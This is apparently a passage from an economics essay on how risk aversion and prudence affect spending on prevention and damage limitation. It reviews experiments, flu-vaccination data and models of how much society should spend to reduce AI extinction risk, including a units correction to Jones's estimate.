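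Unreliability matters much more for damage limitation. Suppose a measure that would certainly have halved the loss is instead equally likely to prevent all of the damage or none of it. The average reduction is the same, but willingness to pay falls from 13.4 to 3.51 at $\gamma=2$, and from 44.1 to 2.05 at $\gamma=4$. The lower amounts are exactly what people would pay to halve the probability of the loss, because a measure that prevents all of the damage half the time also halves the chance of ending up with the loss.

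This explains a result that Briys, Schlesinger and Matthias von der Schulenburg published in 1991. They found that more risk-averse people may spend less on damage limitation if it might fail. Suppose it works with probability $r$. At the best level of spending,

$$p\,r\,(-\ell'(e)-1)\,u'(B_1)=(1-p)\,u'(G)+p\,(1-r)\,u'(B_0),$$

where $B_1$ is wealth after a loss if the measure works and $B_0$ is wealth if it fails. With a perfectly reliable measure, the last term is zero, and greater risk aversion always raises spending. With an unreliable one, people also pay in their poorest state, where a more risk-averse person minds it most. Courbage and colleagues describe this as "the risk of wasting money on self-insurance activities that do not work".

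Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. In 1989, Dean Hiebert showed that more risk-averse people still spend more on damage limitation if they don't know how large the loss would be but know what percentage of it the measure would prevent. Such a measure prevents the most damage when the loss is largest, so spending more on it makes the outcome less variable. Spending more on a measure whose effectiveness is uncertain has the opposite effect.

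Li and Peter also compare the same person with and without uncertainty. Uncertainty always lowers what the person is willing to pay for a given measure to limit damage, but it can raise the best level of effort. A prudent person who is unsure how much they will have after a loss wants more wealth in that situation, and limiting the damage provides it. They therefore do more if extra effort helps at least as much in the worst cases as in the others. In one simulation, the best level of effort rises by 9%. If the uncertainty is about whether effort works at all, extra effort helps least when the outcome is worst. People with relative prudence of up to 2 then do less, at least if limiting damage takes effort rather than money, and more prudent people may do more or less.

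Good news about a technology can also reduce prevention. If a better technology leaves less risk for further effort to remove, people whose prevention takes effort rather than money do less of it. Li and Peter argue that sufficiently risk-averse people who spend money on prevention would spend more, and illustrate this with exponential utility. But in that example, anyone risk-averse enough to meet their condition would buy no prevention with either technology.

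### Probability weighting

Economists developed models of *probability weighting* to describe how people behave, not to advise them. In these models, people treat a loss of probability $p$ as if it had some other weight, $h(p)$. Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas applied one such model, Yaari's *dual theory*, to prevention in 1993. In this theory a dollar is worth the same at every level of wealth, and aversion to risk comes entirely from the weights. A person chooses $e$ to maximise

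$$w-e-h(p(e))\,\ell,$$

and at the best level of prevention $-h'(p)\,p'(e)\,\ell=1$. A risk-neutral person spends until $-p'(e)\,\ell=1$, so what matters is whether the slope $h'(p)$ is above or below one. With $h(p)=\sqrt p$, for example, the slope is above one only if $p$ is below 25%. Konrad and Skaperdas found that a probability threshold determines the effect of greater risk aversion here too. But a nearly total loss does not cause a reversal, as it can under expected utility, because people in this model don't mind paying more when they are poor.

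The benefit of damage limitation, by contrast, depends on the weight $h(p)$ itself. A person who gives a loss too much weight therefore overvalues damage limitation, but may still undervalue prevention if the weight hardly changes when the probability does.

Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and co-authors argue in *When Risk Perception Gets in the Way* (2022) that this insensitivity to changes in probability leads people to do too little prevention. Most people seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, which makes $h$ flat in between. With a commonly used weighting function, $h(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{0.65}}$, lowering a risk from 40% to 30% feels like a reduction of only 6.5 percentage points, while lowering one from 2% to 1% feels like a reduction of 2.1 points. With this function, insensitivity can explain why people neglect common health risks, but it implies that they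 do too much to prevent rare disasters.

A government has little reason to copy the weights people give to probabilities. Lowering a disease risk from 40% to 30% spares one person in ten, however small the change feels. Probability weighting also causes problems for officials who ask people what they would pay for safety. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt showed in 2006 that it can make people's valuations of health risks unstable.

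### Loss aversion

*Loss aversion* means that people mind falling below some reference point more than they enjoy rising above it by the same amount. Its effect on prevention depends on the reference point. Bleichrodt (2022) assumed that people compare outcomes with the best result they can guarantee, which here is $w-\ell$, their wealth if they pay nothing and the loss occurs. Someone who pays for prevention and suffers the loss anyway falls below that level by the amount they paid. Every other outcome is at or above it, so with this reference point loss aversion always makes prevention less attractive.

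Macé and Peter (2021) instead assumed that people compare what happens with what they expected to happen, and found that loss aversion leads people to overreact to unlikely dangers. In a simple version with linear utility, a person maximises

$$w-e-p\,\ell-\Lambda\,p(1-p)\,\ell,$$

where $\Lambda$ measures loss aversion. The last term is the expected disappointment of suffering the loss after having hoped to avoid it. It is largest when $p$ is one half, so prevention reduces disappointment if the loss is already unlikely but can increase it if the loss is likely. With $\Lambda=1$, a person would pay 1.77 to halve a 2% chance of losing 90, about twice as much as someone without loss aversion. To predict whether loss aversion will raise or lower prevention, one therefore has to know what people take as their reference point.

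## What experiments and vaccination data show

In most studies that relate prudence to prevention, prudent people do less of it, as the one-period theory predicts. But the same link also appears where the theory predicts the opposite, and it is unclear whether the shape of people's utility functions explains it.

### How experimenters measure prudence

Most studies use a test that Louis Eeckhoudt and Harris Schlesinger proposed in 2006, in which people choose between two lotteries. In *Higher order risk attitudes, demographics, and financial decisions* (2014), Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen gave five such choices to 3,547 members of a representative Dutch panel. In one of them, a coin toss pays €90 or €60, and the prudent choice is to add a second toss, which wins or loses €20, to the €90 rather than the €60. A person's prudence score is the number of prudent choices they make, and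 about 45% of the panel made all five.

The test does not assume expected utility, so a prudent choice doesn't prove that someone's utility function has a positive third derivative. Masuda and Lee (2018), in *Higher order risk attitudes and prevention under different timings of loss*, prove that people with linear utility would also make the prudent choice every time if they weighted probabilities in the usual way, giving too much weight to the best and worst outcomes. In the example, the prudent option contains the best outcome, €110, and the other option contains the worst, €40.

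The score is also crude, because someone who barely prefers the prudent option each time scores as high as someone who strongly prefers it. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measure the strength of prudence instead. They find the sure amount that a participant values as much as a coin toss between 0 and 140 units of experimental money. If that amount is 60, its utility is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 140. They repeat this for tosses between 0 and 60 and between 60 and 140 to get more points on the utility curve, then use the points to estimate the curve's third derivative. Unlike the paired lotteries, this method assumes expected utility.

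Attitudes to money may also be a poor guide to attitudes to health. *On the Robustness of Higher Order Risk Preferences* reports that people behave differently when the outcomes are not monetary, and when a two-stage lottery is reduced to a single stage.

### Paying to avoid a loss in the laboratory

*Prudence and prevention* (Krieger and Mayrhofer, 2017) reports an early laboratory test in which prudent participants chose significantly less prevention than others. Risk aversion did not predict how much prevention participants chose.

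Masuda and Lee designed a sharper test by changing when the loss occurs. Their 119 students in Osaka and Seoul each had 1,100 units of experimental money and were certain to lose 800, about $15, unless they paid for prevention. Paying $e$ units lowered the probability of loss to $200/(200+e)$, so the maximum payment of 300 lowered it to 40%. A risk-neutral person would pay 200 and face a 50% chance of loss.

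For 69 of the students, the computer determined the loss in the same session. The other 50 paid during the session but learned whether they had lost the money a week later, when they received a further 1,300 units. Eeckhoudt and Gollier's result implies that prudent students should pay less than 200 in the first case, while Menegatti's implies that they should pay more than 200 in the second. The table also gives the best payments for someone with logarithmic utility who ignored all money outside the experiment.

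| | Loss on the same day | Loss a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral person | 200 | 200 |
| Person with logarithmic utility | 96 | 212 |
| Average payment by the students | 180.5 | 182.8 |

The students paid almost the same amount in both cases, although the shortfall from 200 is only weakly significant when the loss came later. Each additional prudent choice out of ten was associated with a payment about 11 units lower when the loss came on the same day and 13 units lower when it came a week later. Menegatti's model predicts the opposite for the later loss, with more prudent people spending more on prevention.

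One possible reason is that the students had their own money and could in effect save, which by Peter's result restores the one-period prediction. But if they took that money into account, the stakes were too small for prudence to matter. A student with $\gamma=4$ and savings of a million yen (about $9,000) should pay within 0.01 units of the risk-neutral amount in both cases. Expected utility therefore fits the results poorly whether or not the students considered their other money.

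Masuda and Lee suggest probability weighting as an explanation. With the weighting function used in the previous section, a small change in a 50% risk feels only about two thirds as large as it is. People would then pay less than a risk-neutral person no matter when the loss occurred. This explanation fits the averages better, but they acknowledge that they cannot test it with their experiment.

### Insurance that may fail to pay

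A choice about unreliable insurance can have the same form as a choice about prevention. Suppose a loss has probability $p$, and an insurer that promises full compensation fails to pay with probability $q$. Buying the policy lowers the chance of an uncompensated loss from $p$ to $pq$, but if the insurer doesn't pay, the buyer bears both the loss and the premium.

In *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt (2021) offered 117 students in Rotterdam insurance that might not pay out. The students had received €25 in cash to cover any losses. In one choice, they faced a 10% chance of losing €17.50 and could pay €1.40 to reduce that chance to 2%. The premium always equalled the reduction in the average loss. The initial probability of loss ranged from 10% to 90%, and in some choices the students did not know this probability, the insurer's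 chance of failing to pay, or both.

The table shows how take-up changed, in percentage points. The students made nine choices that measured risk aversion and nine that measured prudence.

| | All loss probabilities | Loss probabilities of 10–40% |
|---|---|---|
| One more risk-averse choice | +2 | +5 |
| One more prudent choice | −2 | −2 |
| Loss probability higher by 10 percentage points | +4 | +6 |
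| Unknown chance that the insurer fails | −5 | −5 |
| Unknown probability of loss | −2 | +6 |

The first two rows agree with the theory. Risk aversion raised take-up most clearly when a loss was fairly unlikely, and the two figures together imply that it had almost no effect at higher probabilities. One would expect this if many students had a probability threshold in the middle of the range. Prudence lowered take-up, as Eeckhoudt and Gollier predict.

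The last two rows are less certain. The effect of not knowing whether the insurer would pay is only weakly significant at low loss probabilities, and the two-point fall in the bottom row could be chance. The six-point rise is consistent with Snow's result that ambiguity-averse people do more prevention when it reduces ambiguity. But the students' measured ambiguity aversion did not explain how they responded to unknown probabilities.

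Probability weighting may explain the results from Osaka and Seoul, but it does not explain those from Rotterdam in the third row. With linear utility, the usual weights imply that people should be keenest to buy when the probability of loss is low, whereas the Rotterdam students bought more as it rose. Lambregts and colleagues cite work by Johannes Jaspersen and co-authors in which simple rules of thumb generally predicted insurance choices better than expected utility or prospect theory, the best-known theory that includes probability weighting.

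These results provide little evidence about rare disasters. The lowest initial probability was 10%, and no experimenter can impose a loss of nearly everything a person has. Greater caution can reduce spending on preventing a rare loss when the loss is that large. The finding that prudent people buy less protection cannot be extended to a 1% risk without further evidence, because the theory gives no single prediction there.

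### Flu vaccination

In *Prudence and Prevention*, Mayrhofer and Schmitz (2020) looked for the same relationship outside the laboratory. They matched the Dutch panel's lottery choices, some for real money and some hypothetical, with answers about flu vaccination in the previous 12 months. Vaccination counts as prevention because it lowers the chance of catching flu. Their main sample contained 2,038 people over 40, and they adjusted for age, sex, education, health and other characteristics.

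| | Share vaccinated | Effect of one more prudent choice out of five | Difference between people with 4–5 and 0–1 prudent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone over 40 | 45% | −1.2 points | −6.3 points |
| Aged 41–59 | 20% | −0.1 points | +0.3 points |
| Aged 41–59, ill or in poor health | 52% | −4.3 points | −22.6 points |
| Aged 60 or over | 74% | −1.4 points | −7.5 points |

Among people at high risk from flu, the more prudent were less likely to have had a vaccination. The estimates are imprecise, and all the negative differences in the table except the one of 0.1 points are significant only at the 10% level. The 22.6-point figure comes from 153 people. The evidence is somewhat stronger for how many vaccinations people over 60 had received in six years. The average was 2.5, and the number fell by 0.12 with each additional prudent choice. In the journal version, Mayrhofer and Schmitz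 (2025) call their result the first representative evidence that prudent people do less prevention.

The theory probably doesn't explain this result. In the models, prudence discourages prevention because prevention costs money, but flu vaccination was free in the Netherlands for people over 60 and for those with certain illnesses, so the burden was mainly time and discomfort. Prudence may instead be correlated with another trait that makes people less willing to be vaccinated. The models also leave out the benefits of vaccination to others, and the panel data can't show whether people considered them.

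Mayrhofer and Schmitz also studied cancer screening and lung X-rays, which they treat as damage limitation because early detection can make a disease less harmful. The theory's firmest prediction is that more risk-averse people do more to limit damage, but the more risk-averse people in the study did not get more of these tests. If lottery choices about money fail to predict screening, their weak association with vaccination is also less credible.

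### Everyday precautions among teenagers

Schneider and Sutter measured prudence more precisely, but prevention less so. They tested 658 pupils at four German schools, nearly all aged 10 to 18, with payments scaled to their usual pocket money. They then asked about precautions against problems that might arise that day, such as packing food for a long journey, and against more distant ones, such as working for good grades to keep career options open.

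A pupil whose prudence was one standard deviation above average scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on same-day precautions. Prudence had no such relationship with precautions against distant problems, although Menegatti's model predicts a positive one. More risk-averse pupils took more precautions of both kinds. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations for same-day precautions, which was only weakly significant, and 0.17 for precautions against distant problems.

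The usual count of prudent choices, based on three paired lotteries, was not clearly related to either kind of precaution. Studies that use such counts may therefore miss real effects. But the pupils reported their own behaviour, and forgetting to pack lunch does little harm, so the results are weak evidence about how people respond to serious dangers.

### Protecting a group

The studies so far concern people protecting themselves, but preventing a large disaster usually requires many people to contribute. Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2017), in *Adversity is a school of wisdom*, compared prevention with damage limitation in this setting. In their experiment, 280 students in Hamburg played 34 rounds in groups of four, occasionally changing partners. In each round, every student had 25 cents and decided whether to contribute 5 cents to protect the group. Without contributions, there was a 50%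 chance that all four would lose 20 cents each.

In one version, each contribution lowered the probability of the loss by ten percentage points. In another, it lowered the size of the loss by 4 cents per person. In a third, the group faced a certain loss of 10 cents each, and each contribution reduced it by 2 cents. In all three versions, a contribution cost the contributor 5 cents and lowered each member's average loss by 2 cents, for a total of 8 cents across the group. Everyone therefore had an incentive to let others contribute.

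| What a contribution reduced | Share of decisions to contribute |
|---|---|
| Probability of the loss | 59% |
| Size of a possible loss | 38% |
| Size of a certain loss | 26% |

If people maximised expected utility, risk-averse students should have been more willing to cooperate to limit the damage than to lower its probability. Instead, they were more willing to cooperate to lower the probability, and their measured risk aversion did not predict their contributions in any version. *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, a later version of the study, reports the same preference.

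Köke and colleagues think students judged their decisions by what happened afterwards. Someone who pays to reduce the size of a loss always ends the round with less than if they had kept the money, by 1 cent if the loss occurs and 5 cents if it does not. Someone who pays to lower the probability has a one-in-ten chance of being the person who prevents the loss, and then ends up 15 cents better off. Experience therefore discourages paying to reduce the size of a loss more consistently than paying to lower its probability.

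This explanation matters less for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because people have no earlier rounds to learn from. In the first round, 68% of students contributed to lowering the probability of a loss and 58% to reducing its size. This gap of 10 percentage points was half the average gap over the whole experiment.

The students also reacted to losses that told them nothing about future risk. When contributions lowered the probability of a loss, 22% of those who had not contributed did so in the round after a loss, compared with 13% after a round without one. But 79% of contributors contributed again after a loss, compared with 90% after a round without one. The Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes another group experiment, which found that simulated climate disasters raised contributions only temporarily and did not make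 groups more successful overall.

Only one of these group experiments bears directly on whether people neglect rare disasters. In *Voluntary Contributions to Reduce Expected Public Losses*, Claudia Keser and Claude Montmarquette varied the initial probability of a shared loss but kept the average loss the same, so less likely losses were larger. According to Köke and colleagues, people contributed more when the loss was less likely, and less when its probability was ambiguous. The first finding contrasts with the Rotterdam experiment, in which students bought less protection against unlikely losses.

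## How much to spend on lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe

The most detailed calculation of how much a society should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones considers people who care only about their own lives and asks how much income they would give up to make extinction less likely. In the baseline case, they spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, but that figure depends on a mismatch of units. With consistent units, the same assumptions imply spending nothing against a 1% risk, but about 8% of GDP against a 5% risk and 16% against a 10% risk.

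### Jones's model

A typical person has income $y$ and spends $e$ of it on safety. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of $T$ years, with probability $p(e)$. If it doesn't happen, the person lives out the rest of their life, which has utility $V$. With $\beta$ as the weight on the future, the person maximises

$$u(y-e)+(1-p(e))\,\beta V,$$

and at the best level of spending

$$-p'(e)\,\beta V=u'(y-e).$$

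This is Menegatti's two-period model of prevention without saving, applied to a one-off danger of extinction.

To get numbers, Jones assumes a particular relationship between spending and risk. If we measure spending as a share of income, so that $y=1$, the relationship is

$$p(e)=p_0\,\big[(1-f)+f\exp(-\alpha e)\big].$$

Without any spending, the risk is $p_0$. Spending can remove at most a share $f$ of it, and $\alpha$ determines how fast. (Jones writes the risk as $\delta(x)$, with $x$ for spending.)

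In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove up to half of it. A whole year's GDP, spread over the ten years, would remove half of that removable part, which makes $\alpha$ about 6.93. US government agencies value a life at about \$10 million, or 180 years of average consumption for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. After ten years, three quarters of that remains, and discounting at 1% a year reduces it to about 122 years of consumption. Relative risk aversion $\gamma$ is 2. Putting these numbers into the condition for the best level of spending gives

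$$\exp(6.93\,e)=4.23\,(1-e)^{\gamma},$$

where 4.23 is the product of 6.93, the removable risk of 0.5% and the 122 years. The solution is $e=15.8\%$, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also varies the assumptions one at a time. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population.

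Since nobody knows the right values, Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones. The initial risk, for example, could range from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar spent would reduce overall utility. In Jones's equation, this happens when the number 4.23 falls below one, as it would if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk.

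### Correcting the units

In this equation, $e$ is a share of ten years' income, so spending 1% of GDP throughout the period costs a tenth of a year's GDP. But the 122 is measured in single years, so that cost enters the equation as only a hundredth of a year's GDP. This makes safety look ten times cheaper, relative to life, than it is.

In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's slides from August 2025. If the life at stake is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.3 years of consumption, less than a third of its cost. Removing all the removable risk at once would be worth only 0.6 years, or 6% of GDP a year for ten years, so spending 15.8% cannot be right.

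With both sides in the same units, 4.23 becomes 0.42 and optimal spending in the baseline is zero. It would also be zero in most of the simulations. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%.

Many AI researchers think the risk is higher than that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In consistent units, a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. So Jones's conclusion that a selfish society should spend heavily holds at the risks many experts estimate, but not at the 1% the paper presents as cautious.

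### How curvature changes optimal spending

Jones reports results only for $\gamma=2$. The table shows new solutions to the same equation for other values of $\gamma$, in consistent units. The first row also applies to Jones's original baseline, because a 10% risk in consistent units gives the same equation.

| Optimal spending, share of GDP | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=10$ |
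|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, same value of life | 20.8% | 18.0% | 15.8% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| 5% risk, same value of life | 10.8% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| 10% risk, same view of how bad death is | 0% | 5.9% | 15.8% | 33.5% | 59.2% |

In the first two rows, greater curvature of the utility function lowers spending because it reflects a stronger dislike of uneven consumption over time. People in both rows value life at 180 years of consumption, so they would all give up the same amount for a very small cut in the risk. But further sacrifices become painful more quickly when curvature is greater. Once consumption has fallen by 15.8%, giving up another dollar hurts 1.4 times as much as giving up the first if $\gamma=2$, and 5.6 times as much if $\gamma=10$.

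The first two rows hold the value of a statistical life fixed. A more risk-averse person usually places a higher value on it, which is why earlier results on extinction might lead one to expect the opposite. To value life at 180 years of consumption, someone with $\gamma=2$ must regard death as being as bad as living on 18% of today's consumption, while someone with $\gamma=4$ must regard it as only as bad as living on 41%. So the more risk-averse people in these rows also mind dying less.

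The third row assumes that people at every level of risk aversion consider death as bad as living on 18% of today's consumption. Under this assumption, greater risk aversion raises the value of life so much that spending rises from zero to more than half of GDP.

The first two rows are for someone who trusts existing estimates of the value of life but is unsure about $\gamma$. In that case, varying $\gamma$ over its usual range, from 1 to 4, changes optimal spending by less than a third. The third row is for someone who wants to know whether a more risk-averse society should spend more, and there the answer is yes.

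### Accepting risk in exchange for growth

Society can also reduce the risk by building less of the dangerous technology. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simplest version of his model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction.

Society should keep using the AI until the loss from another year's risk equals the gain from another year's growth. Let $v(c)$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at level $c$. The stopping point is where

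$$v(c)=\frac{10\%}{1\%}=10.$$

Jones sets $v$ at 6 for the United States today. It rises with consumption, and the higher $\gamma$ is, the faster it rises.

| | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of using the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Increase in consumption | 55-fold | 57% | 27% |
| Total extinction risk accepted | 33% | 4% | 2% |

If each year of use carried a 2% risk instead, the stopping point would be $v=5$. Since $v$ is already 6 today, society should not use the AI at all, whatever $\gamma$ is.

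When $\gamma$ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility beyond a fixed limit. In a second version with a single, immediate risk, Jones finds that even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% at $\gamma=2$ and 2.6% at $\gamma=3$. But if AI raised growth to 10% a year and also halved the death rate from other causes, people would accept a risk of 29% at $\gamma=2$ and 26.5% at $\gamma=3$, because additional years of life don't lose value as additional consumption does.

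Greater curvature therefore makes society accept less AI risk in the 2023 paper but spend less to reduce that risk in the 2025 one. These results are consistent because both papers fix the value of life at today's level of consumption, and greater curvature makes any large move away from that level less attractive. It reduces how much people gain from becoming richer in the 2023 paper, and increases how much they suffer from becoming poorer to pay for safety in the 2025 paper.

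In the first paper, society decides how much AI to use but can't buy safety, while in the second, AI arrives regardless and society decides only how much safety to buy. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that the two decisions are separate, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If safety requires slower development, people also give up some growth. At high $\gamma$ that growth is worth little, so slowing down becomes more attractive relative to paying for safety out of today's consumption.

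### Willingness to pay in *The Economics of p(doom)*

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk society should accept and how much it should pay to avoid the risk. They compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI takes over the economy and either growth is far faster or everyone dies immediately. In their preferred case, AI raises growth to 30%, the discount rate is 3% and $\gamma$ is 1.5. A planner acting for humanity should then develop the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%.

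That limit falls from 45% at $\gamma=1$ to about 0.001% at $\gamma=2$, a much steeper fall than in Jones's results. The difference arises because Growiec and Prettner fix the level of consumption that is as bad as death, rather than the value of life itself. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For an average American, that level would be little more than a dollar a year.

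The value of life depends heavily on $\gamma$ when the level is this low. A year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption at $\gamma=1$, 430 at $\gamma=1.5$ and 47,000 at $\gamma=2$. Jones's figure, based on how much people value safety in practice, is 6. Using 6 in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their very low limits therefore reflect an implausibly high value of life more than aversion to risk.

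The estimates of willingness to pay are mainly for $\gamma=1$, since at higher values the planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. To avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. If there were instead a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later, the planner would give up about 25%.

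These payments are less drastic than they sound, because they come out of consumption that is growing by 30% a year. Giving up 87.5% of it sets people back only about seven years. A society that had to pay before AI made it rich could not afford to give up nearly as much.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity is investing far too little in AI safety. But willingness to pay is the most it could be worth spending to remove a danger, and their model includes no way for spending to reduce it. If safety research had no effect, it would be right to spend nothing on it, however much people would pay to be safe. Growiec and Prettner also acknowledge that power utility forces them to use the same parameter for attitudes to risk and attitudes to timing.

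### Adding up the lives at stake

A government can apply the same reasoning without a utility function. If a US life is worth \$10 million, cutting the risk of death for 340 million Americans by one percentage point is worth \$34 trillion, which is more than a year's GDP. Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending \$100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP. Ten years of this spending would total \$1 trillion, which would pass a cost-benefit test if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. Under Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, the spending would lower a 1% risk by 0.01 points and a 10% risk by 0.11 points.

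Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the general case for this approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* As Jones summarises it, standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to reduce existential risk even if it gives no weight to future generations. The argument matters politically because governments would only have to apply the rules they already use for road safety and pollution. People can therefore accept it even if they reject longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

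Jones's calculation assumes that extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Anyone who cares about future generations will think it worse, which strengthens the case for spending. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that governments behave as though extinction were much less bad. By her rough estimate, \$3 billion of US spending on asteroid defence lowered the risk of death for Americans by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That is about \$0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the value Jones uses.

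If the correct value were a tenth of Jones's, optimal spending would be zero even against a 10% risk. But low spending on asteroids is weak evidence about what lives are worth to people. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. She suggests the public may find it hard to judge very small risks, and that countries leave the cost to others. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone, whereas much of the benefit from Covid precautions went to the people who took them.

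Companies face a similar problem. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones compared AI laboratories to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each race because slowing down alone would not stop the others. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh adds that future people cannot pay today's voters to protect them. These arguments explain why actual spending might be too low, but they don't help establish the right amount, which depends on how much risk the money removes.

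### How much risk spending would remove

Jones had no data on how well spending works, so the baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is a guess. In the simulations, this share ranges from 0% to 99%. Uncertainty about this share matters more than uncertainty about $\gamma$.

The table shows optimal spending in consistent units, with Jones's other assumptions unchanged. The first column gives the share of GDP that society would have to spend each year for ten years to remove half the removable risk. The top row corresponds to Jones's baseline.

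| Yearly cost of halving the removable risk | Optimal spending against a 1% risk | Optimal spending against a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of GDP | 0 | 15.8% of GDP |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.87% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.12% |

Optimal spending depends heavily on the size of the risk when safety is expensive, but hardly at all when safety is cheap, because a modest budget then removes most of the risk that can be removed. In the bottom row, a tenfold increase in the risk raises optimal spending by only about 40%. When safety is cheap, people who disagree strongly about the probability of extinction could therefore still agree on a budget.

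The table also shows that optimal spending can rise or fall when safety research proves more cost-effective. If the risk is 1%, optimal spending is zero when halving the risk costs 10% of GDP a year, but 2% of GDP when halving it costs 1% a year. Any further fall in the cost reduces optimal spending.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among research to make its AI more capable, research to make it safer, and services for customers. In the model, the risk of permanently losing human control over AI grows as AI becomes more capable. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers this risk in every later month, so it does the most good early on.

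At full speed, the laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and it takes 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan then lets a regulator move computing power from customers to safety research, mostly in the early months. Customers lose about two months' worth of their normal services. The move lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51% if it is 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it is 25%.

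In both cases, the total danger accumulated over the period falls by a little under half, so the two results reflect the same assumed effectiveness applied to different starting risks. Gan makes clear that the figures come from judgments about risk and are not estimates of the true probabilities. They show how much a reallocation could improve safety if those judgments were right, but they don't test whether safety research works that well.

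If it does, safety is far cheaper than Jones assumes. Two months of one laboratory's services cost much less than a year of the whole economy's output, so Gan's scenario belongs near the bottom of the table.

Gan also considers whether the computing power for safety should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research delays more powerful models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also exposes people to the existing models for longer. The delay is a large sacrifice if the laboratory could give its research computers to customers once the most capable models were finished. In the baseline, taking the power from customers is the smaller sacrifice if they would receive more than 63.5% of it after that point. The answer changes if research already uses a large share. In one leading laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending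 on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. With those figures, Gan finds that cutting capability research is the smaller sacrifice.

### Current spending

The available figures for actual spending are old. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent around \$50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and that in 2022 about 400 people worked on AI alignment, the part of safety research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They note that this number has surely risen since, as has the number of people working to make AI more capable. They also cite a 2024 estimate that only 1–3% of publications on AI are about safety.

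Company commitments are another indication, though companies may not spend what they promise. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This seems likely even after correcting the units, provided that more money would reduce the risk. The smallest positive amount in the table above, 0.09% of US GDP, is about \$27 billion a year. Even if global spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, it would be only \$5 billion.

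Safety researchers could not use \$27 billion at once. That would have been almost \$70 million for each of the 400 people who worked on alignment in 2022. In Jones's model, the first dollars are the most effective and society can spend any amount immediately. In practice, much of the early money would have to go to training researchers and buying computing power, which would delay its effect on the risk. If the danger is only a few years away, that delay makes starting early more important, but also reduces what a sudden large increase in spending could achieve.

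## Dividing AI safety spending between prevention and damage limitation

The estimates above concern spending to make an AI catastrophe less likely. A government could also spend to limit the damage, for example by stockpiling medicine. The best division of a budget between the two depends heavily on whether the catastrophe would leave survivors.

### What each measure changes

| Measure | Main effect |
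|---|---|
| Alignment research, testing before release, slower deployment | Makes a catastrophe less likely |
| Emergency response, backup power and communications, reserves of medicine and food | Limits the damage |
| Monitoring AI systems in use, disease surveillance | Both |

Some of these measures contribute to both prevention and damage limitation. Slower deployment gives developers time to find faults and gives hospitals and power companies time to prepare. Backup systems matter more as other services come to depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than the country can guard against the risks.

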